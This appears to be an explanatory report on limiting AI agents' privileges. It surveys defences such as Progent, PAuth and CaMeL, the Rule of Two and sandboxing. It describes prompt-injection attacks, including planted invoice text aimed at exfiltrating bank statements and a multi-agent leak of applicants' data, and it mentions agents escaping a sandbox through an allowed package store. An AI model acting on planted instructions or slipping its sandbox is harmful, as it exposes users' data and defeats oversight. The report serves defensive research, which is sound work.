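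The commercial objection to single-purpose tools is that customers pay for generality. A company would need a separate tool for every small job, and most jobs are too rare to justify building one. Anthropic says that business users who let its automated check handle approvals complete about 25% more code changes. The difference may arise because keener users are more likely to switch the check on, but companies that see such figures will be reluctant to go back to single-purpose tools.

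Narrow systems can also become broad when someone connects them. Suppose a company has ten services, each with one job, such as reading email, searching files or running database commands. If a model may call any of them in any order, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and nobody will have reviewed most of them. Drexler's services would need coordination too, and a general model that decides which service to call next brings back the task breadth that separating the services was meant to remove.

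This objection doesn't apply to a chain whose order a programmer has fixed. Such a chain can do only what its designer laid out, so it suits work that is the same each time. A fixed script can empty the Temp folder every week, but a person or a more general system still has to find out why the server keeps filling up.

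## Ways of limiting privilege

An agent that investigates why a server's disk keeps filling up needs more access than a script that empties one folder, but it doesn't need an administrator's account. Withholding a permission can stop a harmful action even when the agent misreads its task or an attacker hijacks it, which clearer instructions can't do.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in 1975, writing that every program should use "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle is hard to apply to agents because their job changes with every request, and halfway through they may need access that nobody expected.

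In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. One skill records and charts a user's hours of concentrated work. To chart the last seven days, an agent only has to read local records, but the skill's instructions also make it send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it, so judging the action requires knowing the request. The researchers found actions that exceeded the task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills. When they rewrote skills so that such actions ran only if the task called for them, excess actions fell by 89%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task they tested.

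### Five levels of least privilege

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to "pay Hartley Paper's March invoice and email the receipt to Maria". The company can apply least privilege to this task at five levels:

| Level | Wide privilege | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can see | Every tool the company has connected, including file deletion | Invoice search, payment and email |
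| Whether this step needs the tool | Payment is available from the start | Payment becomes available once the agent has found the invoice |
| What arguments the tool accepts | Any amount to any account | The invoice amount, to Hartley's registered account |
| What data comes back | The whole supplier ledger | The amount, due date and account number |
| What a sub-agent receives | Everything the main agent can do | Permission to send one email to Maria |

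A sub-agent is a second agent to which the main one hands part of the work.

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, work on the top two levels. Their software hides a risky tool until the agent needs it for its next step and a trusted source has confirmed that the agent may use it. An agent that is only summarising an email never sees the tools for sending or deleting mail, so a planted instruction can't make it use them. In their tests, this stopped the targeted attacks while the agent still finished its tasks. The defence failed when text in an email could set the "recipient confirmed" flag. It also doesn't check the arguments the agent gives a tool, so once the payment tool appears, the agent could still pay the wrong account.

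*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system that sets a limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text. The main agent can only propose permissions for each sub-agent within that limit.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should authorise each action separately instead of trusting the agent broadly from the start. Agent frameworks, the software kits that developers build agents with, often don't do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but did not check whether each call was authorised.

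### Progent: rules checked before every tool call

A company can put a checking program between the agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to enforce them. For the Hartley invoice, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the manager's request and the list of tools, and writes the initial rules. One might allow payments only to Hartley's registered account, and another might allow emails only to Maria.
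2. The agent proposes a tool call.
3. The checker compares the call with the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid something. It blocks any call that no rule allows and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can try another way.
4. After the call, the model decides whether the rules might need updating. It makes this decision without seeing the result of the call, which could contain planted instructions. If it decides that they do, it then reads the result and proposes new rules.
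5. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, looks for any call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not. If there is none, the new rules take effect. Otherwise, they need approval.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks whether each proposed rule only narrows what the agent may do. When an agent paying an invoice learns that the amount is $1,200, a rule limiting the payment to that amount passes. If the invoice also contains a planted request to email the company's bank statements to a stranger, and the model is fooled into proposing a rule that allows it, the solver detects the added permission. The agent's permissions can therefore be narrowed automatically, but expanding them requires approval.

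Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

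These results are for a careless user, since the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the rules. With the initial rules and no updates, 2.5% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, none succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is far less work than approving every action.

The tests left out attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as planted text that gets it to book one legitimate hotel instead of another. The checker also doesn't check what the agent writes to its user, so it would not have caught the wrong advice that led to the data exposure at Meta.

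### PAuth: permissions derived from the request

Many websites let outside software act for a user through a standard called OAuth. A bank using OAuth can ask the user whether an agent may make transfers, but typically not whether it may pay $1,200 to a particular recipient. More specific permissions don't help much, because the right amount may depend on information the agent hasn't yet looked up when the user grants permission.

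Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose that each service work out for itself which calls the user's request implies. Their system, PAuth, would handle the invoice as follows:

1. The manager signs the request digitally, and the accounting service and the bank each receive a copy.
2. A language model at each service translates the request into a short program. It sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so planted text can't reach it.
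3. Ordinary software extracts the calls that the service should expect, with a formula for each argument and any conditions. The bank's formula for the amount is "whatever the accounting service returns for Hartley's March invoice".
4. The agent looks up the invoice. The accounting service returns $1,200 in a signed record that also states which lookup produced it.
5. The agent asks the bank to pay and attaches the record. The bank checks the signature, calculates the expected payment and compares it with the request.

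The bank lets the agent pay $1,200 to Hartley, but it asks the manager first if the agent tries to pay $1,201, or $1,200 to somebody else. The agent can't forge the amount because it doesn't have the accounting service's signing key.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that went beyond those tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a spending condition. PAuth stopped all 634. Ordinary OAuth permissions would have allowed every call that used a permitted tool with altered details. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without interrupting the user. The other 29 left something out or referred to a file, and all 100 ran once the researchers had filled in the details.

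A call counted as "stopped" if PAuth asked the user about it, and the user could still approve it. The researchers also wrote the bad calls themselves and issued them after replaying a correct run, so the test measures the checker but not how well a working agent copes with it. PAuth also trusts each service's own data, so if a fraudster gets a false invoice into the accounting system, the bank will pay it.

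Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than cost, because each service, or a trusted intermediary, must run a language model and read the user's request.

MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), stays closer to the existing system. Some OAuth permissions include others, and MiniScope uses this to choose the least permissive sufficient set by solving an optimisation problem. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the problem has only one best solution. An agent might find the Hartley invoice with permission to read either all of March's mail or all mail from suppliers. Neither permission includes the other, so somebody has to decide which grants less access.

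### CaMeL: data that cannot give orders

Progent and PAuth let a hijacked agent try a harmful call and then stop it. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to prevent planted text from changing the agent's plan at all. It develops an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, using two models with different jobs:

1. The planning model reads the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program: find the invoice, extract the amount, pay it, email the receipt.
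2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs each step. It stores the results in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, such as the invoice, a second model does it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as the amount.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against the company's policies before it reaches a tool.

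A sentence in the invoice asking for the bank statements can't add a step, because the plan already exists and the model that wrote it will never read the invoice. The sentence could still corrupt a value, for instance by making the second model return a false account number. The policies in step 4 have to prevent this, perhaps by allowing payments only to accounts in the supplier register.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported in the revised version of their study that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL is poorly suited to some tasks because the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. For example, an agent told to "do whatever Alice's email asks" can't plan its actions until it opens the email.

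CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. They planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent correctly treated it as data. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

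The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The results for all three designs come from different attacks and models, so they don't rank the designs:

| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
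| PAuth | 634 unauthorised calls | All those that only altered details | None without asking the user | 71 of 100 ran without a question, or all 100 after rewording |
| CaMeL on each agent | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | Some loss |
| CaMeL with separate channels | Multi-agent AgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | Some loss, but modest for the strongest models |

The gap between agents rarely mattered in the wider benchmark, but an attacker who knows about it can aim for it.

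### Harmless permissions that combine

Agents can also influence one another through ordinary files. Suppose a support agent reads customers' messages and saves notes in a shared folder, and a payments agent reads those notes before paying refunds. The support agent can't issue refunds and the payments agent doesn't read customers' messages, so each looks safe when reviewed separately. Together, though, they let a customer's message influence a refund through the notes.

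Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that companies should therefore assess what an agent could bring about through the other agents it can influence. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly, and if their permissions span a large enough distance in the organisation. The distance between two resources is:

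d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0 and a department as 1. F runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the resources. If F is 1.5 and the payments agent reads both the notes, which belong to Sales, and a ledger in Finance, then D is 0 and the distance is 0.75. If the notes and the ledger both belong to Finance, D is 1 and the distance is about 0.19. A company that sets its threshold at 0.5 would draw an arrow in the first case but not the second.

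Following the arrows gives each agent's effective autonomy, which for the support agent now includes paying refunds. The method also covers agents that can't open sensitive data themselves but can approve access for others.

An arrow means only that influence is possible. The distance measures how far apart resources are in the organisation, not how much damage an action could do, so the link inside Finance could go unflagged and still lead to the same false refund. Parisel leaves such close links to ordinary access controls. A company with 50 agents has 2,450 possible arrows, so the method is most useful for choosing which connections a person should examine.

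### Sandboxes, credentials and backups

Simpler measures limit the damage when a rule is wrong. Anthropic argues that a sandbox for a coding agent has to restrict both file and network access, because an agent may be able to use whichever is unrestricted to escape the other restriction. Blocking all outbound traffic except to a few approved destinations is a sensible default, but each approved destination is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents, for example, got out through a package store they were allowed to use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can send secrets in a message that looks ordinary.

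Credentials can be narrower and shorter-lived than most companies make them. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad credential with one that lists the permitted actions and resources. The service checks this list before each action. A third version works only with a private key, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. This version passed all eight of the researchers' tests, including one with a stolen credential. But people wrote the list for each task, so the experiment doesn't show that software could write it.

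A short lifetime mainly prevents later reuse, since an agent can do serious damage before even a five-minute credential expires.

An agent should also have its own account instead of borrowing an employee's. Administrators can then see which actions were the agent's, and can switch the agent off without locking the employee out. The account can start with read-only access, which prevents accidental deletions but not leaks, and gain write access one task at a time.

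Backups help only if the agent can't delete them, even with a credential it finds. A company can keep them in a separate account whose keys are nowhere on the agent's systems, and set the storage to block deletions for 30 days. This would have saved the finance department's invoices even if the request was vague and the agent had an administrator's account on the server. Companies can also monitor agents for harmful behaviour that the agents' permissions allow.

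### The Rule of Two and elastic privilege

Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent to have at most two of the following within one session without human supervision: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers changes such as deletions. Paying the Hartley invoice involves all three, so a person should supervise it.

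The rule still lets an agent with only two of the three work unsupervised, even if it reads strangers' messages and can delete public web pages.

Parkinson and colleagues build the rule into their proposal for "elastic" least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. The agent sees how much of the budget each option would use before choosing, so it can plan to use tools that need lower privileges and return permissions it has finished with.

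Under one possible scale, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, by a multiplier of

s = 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. Under the Rule of Two, s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. With all three it would be infinite, so the system refuses the request. Returning a permission doesn't lower φ, because an agent that has read private data still has it in its prompt. The count resets only when someone ends the session and discards what the agent has read.

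Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether this works, though showing agents the privilege level of their tools reduced over-privileged choices in the experiments described earlier. An agent has no built-in reason to save its budget, so developers would have to give it a reason. Either way, software outside the agent has to enforce the limit.

### Who should do what

Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 divides responsibility for limiting agents' privileges by role. Agent developers should grant permissions for the current task instead of permanently to the agent, prohibit some actions, and build in checks before each tool call and limits on how often an agent can make one. Companies that deploy agents should adapt those permissions to their own setting, decide which actions need fresh approval, and make sure agents don't run with excessive access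 to the host computer. Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access. Whoever controls the finished product should enforce that isolation.

The guidance is voluntary, and its division of labour depends on each party knowing what the others have done. A small firm that installs an agent on an old server may not use a cloud platform, and may assume that the developer's defaults check every call. The audit of agent frameworks suggests that this assumption is often wrong.

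### False refusals and weak enforcement

Tight permissions sometimes block necessary work. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models tried to identify the permissions that tasks required. They omitted some necessary permissions and granted others that were sensitive or never used. Making such a model stricter would reduce the unwanted grants but increase the omissions, so adjusting strictness alone can't fix both.

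Each false refusal wastes somebody's time. If the user has to approve an exception, the system depends again on people who approve almost everything. If nobody is available, the work stops, and administrators may grant a broader permission to prevent another stoppage.

Agents that work through a screen are harder to restrict because their only tools are general actions such as "click here" and "press this key". A rule can forbid a tool called "delete invoice", but the same click might open a calendar or empty a folder, depending on what is on the screen. For agents that use web browsers, Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system that checks the requests a browser sends to websites. It can recognise an attempt to delete something from the request, however the agent clicked. The system needs information from each website's developers, and desktop programs don't necessarily send such requests.

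The software that enforces these limits can have faults of its own. CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security. Progent can protect an existing agent without changes to the agent's code, but in that mode it doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

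Designers also have to decide what happens when a rule for checking an agent's tool calls crashes. The checker in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) can be set to let the call through or to block it. Letting it through keeps the agent working but gives attackers a reason to make rules crash. Blocking it is safer, but an ordinary software bug can then halt a company's payments.

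### An ambiguous request has no definite least privilege

Least privilege means granting only the access a job requires, so when the job is vague, the right level of access is unclear too. Suppose the office manager's server had Progent when the manager typed "clean up old files". A language model would have to turn those words into rules. If it took "old" to mean created before 2022, the rules would allow the agent to delete the invoices, and the checker, working as designed, would let the deletions through. If it chose a narrower meaning, the agent might free too little space and have to request more access. The rule-writer and the agent may also be copies of the same model, in which case they could easily misread the instruction in the same way.

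Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and assume that the user's request is clear. They rightly say that clear wording isn't enough, since under OAuth even an agent asked to "transfer exactly $100 to Bob" gets permission to transfer any amount. But their own method, PAuth, also needs clear wording. One of the 29 tasks that it could not fully authorise asked the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in a messaging program. No calculation can determine which channels are necessary. The reworded task names two of them.

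An agent could look up the missing details, rewrite the request and ask the user to confirm it. Confirming once is less work than approving every call, but the user has to notice any errors in the rewritten request. A manager who has forgotten that the finance department needs its old invoices might well confirm a request that lists the folder containing them.

Limits that don't depend on the request are more reliable here. Progent lets a company write permanent rules that task-specific rules can't override. A ban on deleting anything in the finance folder would have protected the invoices there, whatever the manager meant by "old". But somebody has to know in advance that the folder matters. And if an employee had saved some of the invoices elsewhere, only a backup the agent couldn't reach would have protected those.
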